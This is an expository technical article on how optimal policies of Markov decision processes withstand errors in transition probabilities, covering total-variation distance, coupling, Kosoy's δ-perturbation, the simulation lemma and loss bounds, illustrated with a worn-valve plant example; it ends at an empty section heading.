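# How well optimal policies withstand errors in the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process

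## Markov decision processes, safe and catastrophic states, and the distance between two models

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, a decision-maker, called the agent, observes the state of the world and chooses an action. The agent receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists, ecologists and engineers use it, and it is the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards how to act.

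A planner needs the transition probabilities to find the best policy, but rarely knows them exactly. It usually estimates them from data or takes them from an expert, solves the problem as if they were correct, and then acts in a world whose probabilities are somewhat different. The resulting policy often loses little value, but it can lose a great deal if the error hides a path to a state from which the planner cannot return. Much of the theory of model error concerns the difference between these two cases.

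### The model and its optimal policies

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define a finite Markov decision process by five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (excluding 1), and a transition kernel P. For each state s and action a, the kernel gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. When the model has errors, there are two kernels: the nominal kernel P₀, which the planner assumes, and the true kernel P, which governs the environment.

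We can assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 without loss of generality. Adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the set of optimal policies (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

A policy π is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left and the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain, a random walk among the states. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions:

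L(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Under a fixed policy, the transition probabilities form a matrix. *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (Pal and Mesikepp, 2025) defines a transition matrix as one with no negative entries and with rows that each sum to one. The t-th power of the matrix contains the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. Combining one policy with two kernels therefore gives two chains, one that the planner used in its calculations and one that the agent actually follows.

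To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the expected discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s.

With rewards between 0 and 1, this sum lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The upper limit is the horizon, the number of steps that effectively count. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one.

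Multiplying V by (1 − γ) gives the normalised value v, which is a weighted average of the rewards and lies between 0 and 1 whatever the discount factor. If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, v is also the expected reward on the last step, and the horizon is the average number of steps before the process stops.

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, which in normalised form is

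v(s) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The right-hand side weighs the reward now against the value of wherever the action leads. If one puts two different guesses for v into it, the results differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeated substitution therefore converges, and it can only converge to one solution. Grand-Clément proves from this that some policy which always takes the same action in the same state is optimal from every starting state at once, even against rivals that remember the entire past.

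That theorem applies to a single fixed kernel P. Changing P may change both the values and the best actions, in ways that are hard to predict from the change itself. Grand-Clément gives a five-state example in which the value of the first state contains a product of two transition probabilities, because the agent must pass through two uncertain steps. Longer paths give products of more probabilities. Errors in single steps compound along a path, and the value is in general neither a linear nor a convex function of the kernel.

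The words "from every starting state" also matter. A policy that is optimal only from one given start may take any action in states it never reaches under the nominal kernel. This is harmless under the nominal kernel, but if the true kernel leads the agent into such a state, its actions there may be arbitrary.

### Safe, dangerous and catastrophic states

A state is absorbing if every action leads back to it with probability one. An absorbing state that gives the same reward c at every step has normalised value c. Grand-Clément's five-state example has three absorbing states, with rewards of 1, ½ and −1 (this example does not restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1). The agent's only real concern is which of the three it ends up in.

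The definition of a Markov decision process distinguishes good states from bad ones only through rewards and transitions. Three informal labels are useful for discussing safety. A state is catastrophic if value is permanently lost there. The simplest example is an absorbing state with reward 0, but a group of low-reward states with no way out also qualifies. A state is dangerous if the catastrophe has not happened but may happen at any step, and safe if no catastrophe is imminent. The formal definitions vary between frameworks, and the differences affect what can be proved in each.

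Whether a state is dangerous depends on the kernel. If a state is dangerous under the true kernel but safe under the nominal one, the planner cannot detect the danger from the nominal kernel and needs another source for the label.

### Total-variation distance

To say that two kernels are close, one first needs a distance between two probability distributions. The most common choice in this subject is total variation. For distributions p and q over finitely many outcomes k, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

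TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|.

An equivalent definition, which Chen and colleagues use, is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any event, an event being any set of outcomes:

TV(p, q) = max over events A of |p(A) − q(A)|.

Pal and Mesikepp prove that the two agree. Let B be the set of outcomes to which p gives at least as much probability as q. Both distributions sum to one, so the surplus of p over q on B equals its deficit everywhere else. The sum of absolute differences counts this amount twice, and the factor ½ corrects for that. No other event has a larger gap, since removing an outcome from B reduces the surplus or leaves it unchanged, and adding an outcome from outside B adds a deficit.

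Their worked example is a walker on a ring of five places who moves to either neighbouring place with equal probability. After three steps from place 1, the probabilities of being at places 1 to 5 are 0, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. The distance from the uniform distribution, which gives 1/5 to each place, is 0.35. The two distributions differ most on the event that the walker is at place 2 or 5, which has probability 0.75 after the three steps and 0.40 under the uniform distribution.

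Total variation ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. The L1 distance is the same sum without the ½, so it is twice as large, and it helps to check which one a paper uses before comparing its bounds with others. If f is any function with values between 0 and 1, its expectations under p and q differ by at most TV(p, q). When state values are normalised to this range, total variation therefore limits the planner's error in the expected value of the next state.

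The distance does not depend on which outcomes gain the probability. In total variation, moving 0.001 of probability from a dangerous state to a safe one is an error of the same size as moving it to a catastrophic one.

A kernel is a whole collection of distributions, one for each state and action. The natural distance between two kernels is the largest total-variation distance between corresponding entries:

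d(P₀, P) = max over s and a of TV(P₀(· | s, a), P(· | s, a)).

For any policy, corresponding rows of the two resulting Markov chains are then also within d of each other, because each row is an average over actions.

### Coupling

Total variation has a third description, based on couplings, which makes it clearer than the formulas do why total variation suits processes that unfold in time. A coupling of p and q is a way of drawing two outcomes, X and Y, together so that X alone has distribution p and Y alone has distribution q. X and Y may depend on each other in any way.

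The simplest case is a pair of coins that come up heads with probabilities p and q. Levin's *Coupling* compares two ways of tossing them. If the coins are tossed independently, they disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. The second method draws one random number uniformly between 0 and 1, and each coin shows heads if the number is below that coin's probability of heads. The coins then disagree only if the number falls between p and q, which happens with probability |p − q|. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the coins disagree half the time under the first method and one time in ten under the second.

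The difference |p − q| is also the total-variation distance between the two coins, and no coupling can make them disagree with lower probability. In general, the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling of two distributions p and q can achieve is TV(p, q), so two distributions at distance d can be drawn jointly so that the outcomes agree with probability 1 − d. The 2022 paper *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* shows that in every such optimal coupling, both draws land on a given outcome with probability equal to the smaller of the probabilities that p and q assign to it.

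The same argument applies at every step of a decision process. Suppose one copy of the agent runs in the nominal model and another in the true environment, starting in the same state and following the same policy, with their actions and next states coupled. If the copies are still together, they separate at the next step with probability at most d. They therefore share their first T steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ, which is never less than 1 − Td. For small d, the bound (1 − d)ᵀ is about 37 per cent when T = 1/d. Whether an error of a given size is small or large therefore depends on the number of steps that count.

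### A plant with a worn valve

In a three-state example, an agent runs a plant. In the dangerous state D, the plant has a worn valve, and at each step the agent can "work" or "repair". Working gives a reward of 1 and leaves the plant in D. Repairing gives a reward of 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.1, which moves the plant to the safe state S. S is absorbing and gives a reward of 0.9 per step. The catastrophic state C is also absorbing and gives a reward of 0. Under the nominal kernel, no action in D or S leads to C. Under the true kernel, each step taken in D leads to C with probability δ = 0.001, whatever the action, and the other transition probabilities from D are multiplied by 0.999.

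| State and action | Reward | Next state, nominal kernel | Next state, true kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, work | 1 | D: 1 | D: 0.999; C: 0.001 |
| D, repair | 0.9 | S: 0.1; D: 0.9 | S: 0.0999; D: 0.8991; C: 0.001 |
| S, any action | 0.9 | S: 1 | S: 1 |
| C, any action | 0 | C: 1 | C: 1 |

The total-variation distance between the kernels is 0.001 in both rows for D and 0 in the rows for S and C, so d(P₀, P) = 0.001. In the optimal coupling, each step in D sends the plant to C with probability 0.001 and otherwise follows the nominal kernel. A kernel altered by such a mixture in its dangerous states is a δ-perturbation of the nominal one.

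Under the nominal kernel the best plan is to work forever. That pays 1 at every step and has normalised value 1, which no policy can exceed when rewards stop at 1. The Bellman equation confirms that even a single attempt at repair is a mistake. With v(D) = 1 and v(S) = 0.9, repairing once and then returning to the best plan is worth

(1 − γ) × 0.9 + γ × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9 + 0.09γ,

which is below 0.99 for every discount factor. The planner has no reason to touch the valve.

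Under the true kernel, an agent that works forever eventually enters C with probability one, after 1,000 steps on average. A repair takes about ten steps. The policy of working forever is therefore worth less than 1 under the true kernel, and how much less depends on how the horizon compares with those 1,000 steps. A planner who has only the nominal kernel does not know that the agent will enter C after 1,000 steps on average.

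A planner can handle this kind of error in five main ways. The planner can accept the nominal plan and prove a bound on its loss, given a bound on the distance between the kernels. A more cautious planner can solve a robust Markov decision process, the subject of Grand-Clément's notes, by choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of possible kernels. If the model is assumed to err only in dangerous states, the agent can hand decisions there to an advisor, an outside decision-maker who knows how to avoid the catastrophe. The planner can also ignore reward and prove that an agent that reached its safe states under the old kernel still reaches them under the new one. Finally, the planner can cap the probability of catastrophe and accept only policies that stay under the cap for every kernel in the set.

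## How a perturbation of a kernel or a policy is defined

In the plant with the worn valve, the true kernel lies within 0.001 of the nominal one, and the two differ only in state D. Two general assumptions can describe this error. The first specifies only the size of the error and allows it in any state and in any direction. The second also specifies its form. In a dangerous state, the environment follows a benign kernel except for a small probability that something else happens, and in all other states it follows the benign kernel exactly. Both assumptions fit the plant with an error size of 0.001, but they lead to very different guarantees.

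### The total-variation ball

The total-variation ball of radius ε around the nominal kernel P₀ contains every kernel P for which

TV(P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a)) ≤ ε for every state s and action a.

Chen and colleagues build the ball from separate sets of distributions, one for each state and action. Any combination of one distribution from each set is a kernel in the ball, so an error in one row of the kernel does not limit the errors in the others. This property is called (s, a)-rectangularity.

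The ball is usually centred on whatever kernel the planner has. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025), the centre is an estimate of the true kernel, and the radius limits how wrong the estimate can be. Total variation is symmetric, so if the true kernel is within ε of the estimate, the estimate is also within ε of the true kernel.

The ball also allows equally large errors in every state. The ball of radius 0.001 around the plant's nominal kernel contains the true kernel. It also contains a kernel under which the plant moves from the safe state S to C with probability 0.001 at each step, and another under which the ruined plant returns from C to D with the same probability. An agent that knows only the radius can't assume that the plant will stay safe in S.

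### Kosoy's δ-perturbation

Kosoy, in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, adds a division of the states into safe, dangerous and corrupt ones. (DRL is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent may hand a decision to an advisor.) In the plant these are S, D and C. Let P be the actual kernel and B a benign one, with the same states, actions and rewards. The two kernels agree exactly outside the dangerous states. In a dangerous state s, and for every action a,

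P(· | s, a) = (1 − δ) B(· | s, a) + δ ζ,

where δ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and ζ is any distribution over next states. ζ may be different for each state and action.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) interprets this kind of formula as a random choice at each step. The environment follows the benign kernel with probability 1 − δ and an arbitrary one with probability δ. We call the second outcome an accident. In the plant, B is the nominal kernel, and every accident leads to C.

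Kosoy calls the benign process the "δ-perturbation" because the construction starts from the real process and alters it until the catastrophe is gone. This can confuse readers, since many people would call the real process the perturbed one. Whichever process gets the name, the actual kernel is the mixture, and the benign kernel is one of its components. The definition doesn't require the benign kernel to be anyone's model of the world. In the plant, it matches the nominal kernel only because the planner overlooked the danger.

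In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) use this mixture under the name R-contamination and trace it to Peter Huber's 1965 work on robust statistics. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same set as one in which any transition has a small probability of being disturbed arbitrarily. Both papers allow accidents in every state, whereas Kosoy allows them only in dangerous states.

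This restriction has more effect than one might expect. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that if a planner guards against the worst contamination in every state, it ends up with the optimal policy of the ordinary nominal process, only with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − R). In the worst case, every accident leads to the state with the lowest value. The expected value of the next state is then

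(1 − R) × (its expected value under the nominal kernel) + R × (the lowest value of any state).

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it adds the same constant to every value and doesn't change how actions rank. The problem is then equivalent to the nominal one with a shorter horizon. The paper presents this as a limit on the usefulness of such sets, and the plant example illustrates it. Under the nominal kernel, working is best for every discount factor. A planner that allows for accidents in every state therefore still works forever, since S would be as exposed as D and repairing would gain nothing. But if accidents can happen only in D, S is worth reaching when the horizon is long enough.

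### From the mixture to a distance, and not back

A mixture is always close to its main ingredient. For any event A, the formula gives

P(A) − B(A) = δ (ζ(A) − B(A)).

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the left side is at most δ in absolute value. Total variation is the largest such difference over all events, so TV(P, B) ≤ δ. The distance is exactly δ × TV(ζ, B), which equals δ when accidents lead only to states that have probability 0 under the benign kernel, as in the plant.

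Every δ-perturbation therefore lies in the ball of radius δ. Wang and Zou note the same inclusion for contamination sets but infer that the ball is the less conservative of the two. This looks backwards, because the ball is the larger set, so planning for its worst member is at least as conservative as planning for the worst member of the contamination set.

The converse fails. Suppose that there are two possible next states, with benign probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and actual probabilities (0.6, 0.4). The distance is 0.1. For the actual distribution to be a mixture, each outcome must keep at least a share 1 − δ of its benign probability. The second outcome has only 0.4 left of 0.5, which is 80 per cent, so δ must be at least 0.2. This value is enough:

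(0.6, 0.4) = 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1, 0).

In general, the smallest δ that works is the largest proportional loss of any outcome,

δ = max over k of (1 − pₖ / bₖ),

where pₖ and bₖ are the actual and benign probabilities of outcome k, and k runs over the outcomes with bₖ > 0. Total variation adds up the absolute losses instead. An outcome that was rare to begin with can lose everything at almost no cost in total variation, while the mixture would need δ = 1.

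This particularly affects transitions out of a bad state, such as repairs. Suppose a repair succeeds with probability 0.1 under the nominal kernel. A ball of radius 0.1 around that kernel contains a kernel under which repairs never succeed, because the error can remove the whole 0.1. Under a mixture with δ = 0.1, a repair still succeeds with probability at least 0.09, because the mixture keeps at least nine tenths of each nominal transition probability.

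### Why the benign process is the one without the catastrophe

The smallest δ depends on which distribution is treated as benign. It is 1/6 when (0.6, 0.4) is benign and (0.5, 0.5) is actual, and 0.2 when the two are swapped. The plant is the extreme case. Mixing 0.001 of C into the nominal kernel gives the true one, but no δ below 1 turns the true kernel into the nominal one, because mixing can add a transition such as the one to C but cannot remove it.

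Kosoy needs a comparison process in which it is possible to avoid the catastrophe with certainty. The benign kernel therefore can't be a mixture made up mainly of the catastrophic one, because every catastrophic transition would remain in it with nearly its full probability. The catastrophic kernel has to be the mixture instead. In the essay, a "mitigation policy" takes only actions that cannot lead from a dangerous state to a corrupt one or from a safe state to an unsafe one. It is "proper" if it also reaches safety with probability one. Under the plant's true kernel no mitigation policy exists, since both actions in D can lead to C. Under the benign kernel a mitigation policy can use both actions, and always repairing is proper, but always working is not.

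An experiment by Wang and Zou shows how easily the direction of contamination can be reversed. They trained agents on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, and on Cart-Pole, a balancing task. During training, the environment sent the agent to a uniformly random state with probability p, but the tests used the undisturbed environment. The robust learner earned far more reward than the ordinary one. However, the training kernel was a mixture that included the test kernel, which is the reverse of what the contamination set assumes. The training kernel gave every state some probability, while the test kernel gives most states none after any single move. For R below 1, the contamination set around the training kernel therefore doesn't contain the test kernel, although the two kernels are within p of each other in total variation. The worst-case guarantee for that set can't explain the gain in reward.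 In a separate comparison on a taxi task, the tests did use a harmful mixture, in which the environment moved to the state with the lowest estimated value with probability p.

### Errors in the policy

An agent, or the advisor it consults, may also fail to do what a benign policy would do. Kosoy defines this error in the same way. Let π be the actual policy and β the benign one. They are identical outside the dangerous states, and in a dangerous state s

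π(· | s) = (1 − δ) β(· | s) + δ α,

where α is any distribution over actions. An operator who should always repair the valve, but works by mistake one time in a thousand, follows a policy of this kind with δ = 0.001. Kosoy uses the definition to let an advisor make occasional mistakes in dangerous states, as part of a condition called local sanity.

If both the kernel and the policy have errors, the errors nearly add. With probability 1 − δ the actual policy chooses its action as the benign one would, and given that action, the environment follows the benign kernel with probability 1 − δ. The actual chain of states therefore contains the benign chain with weight (1 − δ)², and the arbitrary part has weight

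1 − (1 − δ)² = 2δ − δ²,

which is less than 2δ. Since one can always raise δ by counting some benign steps as accidents, the combined process is a 2δ-perturbation.

Under the plant's true kernel, the careless operator's chain moves from D to S in one step with probability 0.999 × 0.0999 = 0.0998001. The benign probability was 0.1, so the proportional loss is 0.001999, which is exactly 2δ − δ². The total-variation distance between the two rows is still only 0.001, because a mistaken "work" leaves the plant in D, where it would probably have been anyway.

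Kosoy applies the 2δ rule to an agent that may delegate to an advisor. Delegation becomes an extra action whose next-state distribution is the average over the actions the advisor might choose. The kernel contributes an error after every action, and the advisor contributes another after delegation, so 2δ bounds the total error for every action of the enlarged process.

Similarly, in total variation, if the kernels are within ε of each other and the two policies' action distributions are within η in every state, the resulting chains are within ε + η. The actions can be coupled so that they differ with probability at most η, and when they agree, the next states can be coupled so that they differ with probability at most ε.

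### How errors add up along a path

When the error is a mixture, two copies of the agent can be coupled so that the benign copy runs undisturbed and the actual copy follows it until the coin shows an accident. After n steps in dangerous states, the copies still coincide with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.

For δ = 0.001, the two processes differ within the first 50 steps with probability at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. Over 5,000 steps the bound is about 0.993. These bounds are exact for an agent that works forever in the plant, because it never leaves D and every accident ends in C. Its probability of catastrophe is therefore about 0.049 after 50 steps and 0.993 after 5,000.

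The exponent counts only steps in dangerous states. If the agent gets to safety and stays there, it faces no further accidents, however long it goes on acting. The time τ at which it gets there is random, so the probability that no accident ever happens is an average over τ:

q = E[(1 − δ)^τ],

where the expectation is taken in the benign process. Kosoy's Proposition A.6 uses this quantity to compare the two processes over their entire infinite histories. It assumes that in safe states the policy takes only actions that lead to safe states with certainty. The proposition then limits the total-variation distance between the actual and benign distributions of histories:

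TV(actual, benign) ≤ 2(1 − q).

The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares the actual and benign distributions through a third, the distribution of actual histories given that no accident occurs. Accident-free histories have total probability q, so this third distribution is within 1 − q of the actual one. It differs from the benign distribution because a history that takes τ steps to reach safety avoids accidents with probability (1 − δ)^τ, so shorter histories are overrepresented. This difference is also at most 1 − q, and the triangle inequality gives a total of at most 2(1 − q).

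The explicit coupling doesn't need the factor, because its benign copy runs to the end whether or not the actual copy has had an accident. There is therefore no need to correct for selecting only runs without accidents, and the distance is at most 1 − q. The difference doesn't affect Kosoy's main result, because its bounds hold only up to constant factors.

Kosoy's histories consist of actions and observations rather than states, so the proof must first translate the benign kernel into probabilities of observations. It multiplies the actual probability of each observation by the ratio of the benign to the actual probability of the accompanying state change. Because the actual kernel is a mixture that contains the benign one, any state change that is possible under the benign kernel is also possible under the actual one. The ratio therefore never divides a positive number by zero, and it never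 exceeds 1/(1 − δ).

For most purposes one can replace q by something simpler. The function (1 − δ)^τ is convex in τ, so its average is at least (1 − δ) raised to the average of τ. If the benign policy has mitigation time m, meaning that it takes m steps on average to reach safety, then

1 − q ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ ≤ δm.

The risk is at most the accident rate multiplied by the expected time of exposure.

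### The risk of repairing the valve

Suppose the plant's agent always repairs in state D. Under the benign kernel, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, so the mitigation time is 10 steps and the simple bound is δm = 0.01.

The exact risk is easy to find. Under the true kernel, each step in D leads to S with probability 0.0999 and to C with probability 0.001, and otherwise the agent tries again. When the plant finally leaves D, it goes to C with probability

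0.001 / (0.0999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0099.

This is slightly less than 0.01 because an accident also ends the plant's time in D. The plant spends 9.91 steps there on average instead of 10, with an accident risk of 0.001 at each step. The coupling bound 1 − q gives exactly the same value, 0.0099, while Proposition A.6 gives about 0.0198.

The figure of 0.0099 holds for all time because S is exempt from error. The total-variation ball of radius 0.001 alone does not provide this exemption. It contains a kernel under which both D and S lead to C with probability 0.001 at every step. Under that kernel, the agent that repairs the valve ends in C within 5,000 steps with probability 0.993, the same as the agent that never touches the valve.

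## Planning with the nominal model and bounding the loss

The simplest way to deal with model error is to solve the nominal process as if it were exact and follow the resulting policy. When the nominal kernel is an estimate from observed transitions, this is the certainty-equivalence method, which Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth analyse in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*. It takes no more computation than ordinary planning, and the planner doesn't have to specify in advance which errors to guard against. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) shows that when an agent can sample transitions from any state and action, no other method can guarantee a near-optimal policy from substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

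The main argument for planning with the nominal model applies however the kernel was obtained. If the error per step is small compared with one divided by the horizon, every policy has nearly the same value in the nominal and true models, so the policy that is optimal in the nominal model is nearly optimal in the true one.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the change in a fixed policy's value when the transition kernel changes. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to determine how accurate the model of a state must be before an agent that learns while acting can rely on it. Their lemma limits the error in each transition probability, and the accuracy it requires becomes stricter as the number of states grows. Limiting the total-variation distance between corresponding rows of the two kernels instead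 removes the number of states from the bound.

Suppose that d(P₀, P) ≤ ε, and fix a policy. Let v₀ and v be its normalised values under the nominal and true kernels, and let L₀ and L be the transition matrices of the two resulting Markov chains. Each value function satisfies a Bellman equation in which an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. When we subtract one equation from the other, the immediate rewards cancel:

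v(s) − v₀(s) = γ Σ [L(s, s′) − L₀(s, s′)] v(s′) + γ Σ L₀(s, s′) [v(s′) − v₀(s′)].

The first sum is the difference between the expectations of v under two distributions that are at most ε apart. Since v lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most ε. The second sum is an average of value errors, so it is at most Δ, the largest value error in any state. Therefore Δ ≤ γε + γΔ, which gives the linear bound

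|v(s) − v₀(s)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ).

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the horizon minus one. With an error of 0.001 and a horizon of 100 steps, the policy's value changes by at most 0.099. Many papers state the lemma for unnormalised values, where the bound is γε/(1 − γ)² and grows roughly with the square of the horizon. One factor of the horizon appears only because unnormalised values themselves grow with the horizon.

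### The sharper bound from coupling

The linear bound exceeds 1 for long horizons, although two normalised values can never differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion in the proof, which adds the full error at every step, even after the accumulated errors exceed the total probability of 1.

They avoid this by tracking the overlap of the two state distributions, which is one minus their total-variation distance. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, the same bound as for two coupled copies of the agent. While the copies are together they receive the same rewards, and once they separate their rewards differ by at most 1. Hence

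|v(s) − v₀(s)| ≤ (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = γε / (1 − γ + γε),

where the sum runs over all t from 0.

If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and the copies separate at each transition with probability ε, this bound is the probability that they separate before the process stops. It stays below 1 whenever γ is below 1. For small ε it is close to the linear bound, which Lobel and Parr identify as its first-order approximation.

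They also show that no bound that depends only on γ and ε can be tighter. Their example has two absorbing states, with rewards 1 and 0. The error makes the first state lead to the second with probability ε at each step. The first state's value then falls from 1 to (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γε), a loss equal to the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that better results must come from changing the objective used to train the model, since a finer analysis of the same error can't help.

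### From one policy to the planner's choice

The simulation lemma compares one policy under two kernels, whereas a planner's loss compares two policies under the true kernel. Let π₀ be optimal under the nominal kernel and π* under the true one. For a given starting state,

v(π*) − v(π₀) = [v(π*) − v₀(π*)] + [v₀(π*) − v₀(π₀)] + [v₀(π₀) − v(π₀)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π₀ is the best policy under the nominal kernel. Each of the other brackets is the value error of a single policy. The planner's loss is therefore at most twice the bound for a fixed policy:

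loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ + γε).

The factor of two covers the case in which the model undervalues the best policy and overvalues the one the planner chooses.

Showing that the model's optimal value is nearly right does not bound the loss from using its optimal policy. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (2016) gives a three-state counterexample. A simpler one has two actions, one leading to an absorbing state with reward 1 and the other to an absorbing state with reward 0. If the model swaps the two actions' transitions, its optimal value is exactly right, but its optimal policy earns no reward in the true process.

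Errors in value harm the planner's choice only if they change which policy ranks first. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which studies agents that choose among options by predicting their results, shows that the choice is optimal if the best option leads the others by more than twice the value error. The same argument applies if the lead is measured in the nominal model, where the planner can compute it.

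### Working and repairing under the true kernel

In the plant with the worn valve, working forever has normalised value 1 under the nominal kernel, and repairing until the plant is safe has value 0.9. The Bellman equation for working under the true kernel is v(D) = (1 − γ) + 0.999γ v(D), since the catastrophic state C has value 0. Its solution is

v(D) = (1 − γ) / (1 − 0.999γ).

For repairing, the equation is

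v(D) = 0.9(1 − γ) + γ [0.0999 × 0.9 + 0.8991 v(D)],

and its solution is

v(D) = [0.9(1 − γ) + 0.08991γ] / (1 − 0.8991γ).

| Discount factor | Horizon | True value of working | True value of repairing | Loss of the nominal plan | Coupling bound for one policy | Bound on the planner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.910 | 0.892 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.891 | 0.391 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
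| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.891 | 0.800 | 0.909 | 1.818 |

The transition kernel has an error of 0.001 in every row. With γ = 0.99, working is still the best policy, so planning with the nominal model loses nothing. With γ = 0.9999, the same plan loses 0.800 out of a possible 0.891.

The policy of working attains the coupling bound at every discount factor, because states D and C form Lobel and Parr's example. Repairing loses less than 0.01 in every row. The bound for a fixed policy is the same for both, because it does not depend on how long each one exposes the plant to the error.

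Repairing overtakes working at a horizon of about 122 steps, long before the 1,000 steps that an agent that always works lasts on average. Working leads by only 0.1 in the model, so a modest risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel the lead. The test that compares this lead with twice the coupling bound is more conservative, and certifies working as optimal only up to about 53 steps.

### Mastin and Jaillet's loss bounds

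In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet bound the planner's loss directly, without first bounding the loss of a fixed policy. The planner works backwards from the last stage using estimated probabilities and stores the chosen actions in a table. The agent then takes its actions from the table while the system follows the true probabilities. States, rewards and probabilities may differ from stage to stage.

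They split the loss into two parts. The estimation error is the difference between the true optimal value and the model's optimal value. The policy error is the difference between the model's optimal value and what the stored policy really earns. Let k be the limit on total-variation distance, M the most that the remaining stages can pay, and f the largest estimation error at the next stage. Then the estimation error one stage earlier is at most

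γ [kM + (1 − k) f].

To inflate the model's value, an adversary would shift probability k from the worst next state to the best, which adds kM. Only the remaining probability, 1 − k, can carry errors from the later stage. To prove that the adversary can't do better, Mastin and Jaillet bound a multilinear programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns are multiplied together. The policy error satisfies the same inequality.

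For an infinite horizon, adding the two parts gives 2γk/(1 − γ + γk) in normalised value, which is twice the coupling bound. For T undiscounted stages and a terminal reward, with each reward at most 1, the first-order bound on the loss is kT(T + 1). The most anyone can earn is T + 1, so to first order the planner loses at most a fraction kT of that total.

They also construct a family of undiscounted examples that attains their exact finite-horizon bound, provided that T is at most (1 − k)/k. The one-stage case, with k = 0.1, shows how both parts of the loss can occur at once:

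- Path A really offers a prize of 1 with probability 0.1 and a prize of 1/9 with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.2. The model moves the first 0.1 of probability to an outcome that pays nothing, and path A appears to be worth 0.1.
- Path B really pays nothing. The model assigns it a prize of 1 with probability 0.1, so it also appears to be worth 0.1.

A tiny immediate bonus for path B breaks the tie, and the planner loses 0.2, or 2k. The factor of two is therefore necessary in general. Mastin and Jaillet think such cases are unlikely in practice, because their analysis covers only the worst case. The model undervalues one path and overvalues the other in this example, whereas in the plant it overvalues both policies, so the errors partly cancel.

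### The range of the value function

All these bounds assume that an error can move the agent from a state worth 1 to a state worth 0. If the states have similar values, misplaced probability matters much less. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson states the simulation lemma as an exact identity that makes this visible. One obtains it by substituting the formula for v − v₀ into its own last term again and again. In normalised value,

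v(s) − v₀(s) = Σ γᵗ⁺¹ E₀[Σ (L(sₜ, s′) − L₀(sₜ, s′)) v(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over all t from 0, the inner one over next states s′, and E₀ is the expectation over a run that starts in s and follows the nominal kernel.

Adding a constant to v leaves the inner sum unchanged, because every row of both matrices sums to one. Only the range of v matters, meaning the difference w between its largest and smallest values:

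|v(s) − v₀(s)| ≤ w × γε / (1 − γ).

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove a bound of this form. Their bound has an extra factor of 2, which is unnecessary when total variation is defined as half the L1 distance. They point out that the agent cannot control the kernel error but can choose a policy with a smaller range of values. Since the worst states determine much of the range, their algorithm requires the average return in the worst fraction of runs to stay above a threshold. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies withstood disturbances better than policies from the standard methods they tested.

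The identity also holds with the two kernels swapped, so the planner can bound its loss using the range w₀ of the nominal optimal values, which it knows. The loss is at most 2w₀γε/(1 − γ). Half of this bounds how far the true optimal policy's value can exceed the nominal optimal value, which can happen only through the kernel error because no action improves on the nominal optimum under the nominal kernel. The other half bounds how far the nominal policy can fall short of its predicted value.

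### Errors in the choice of action

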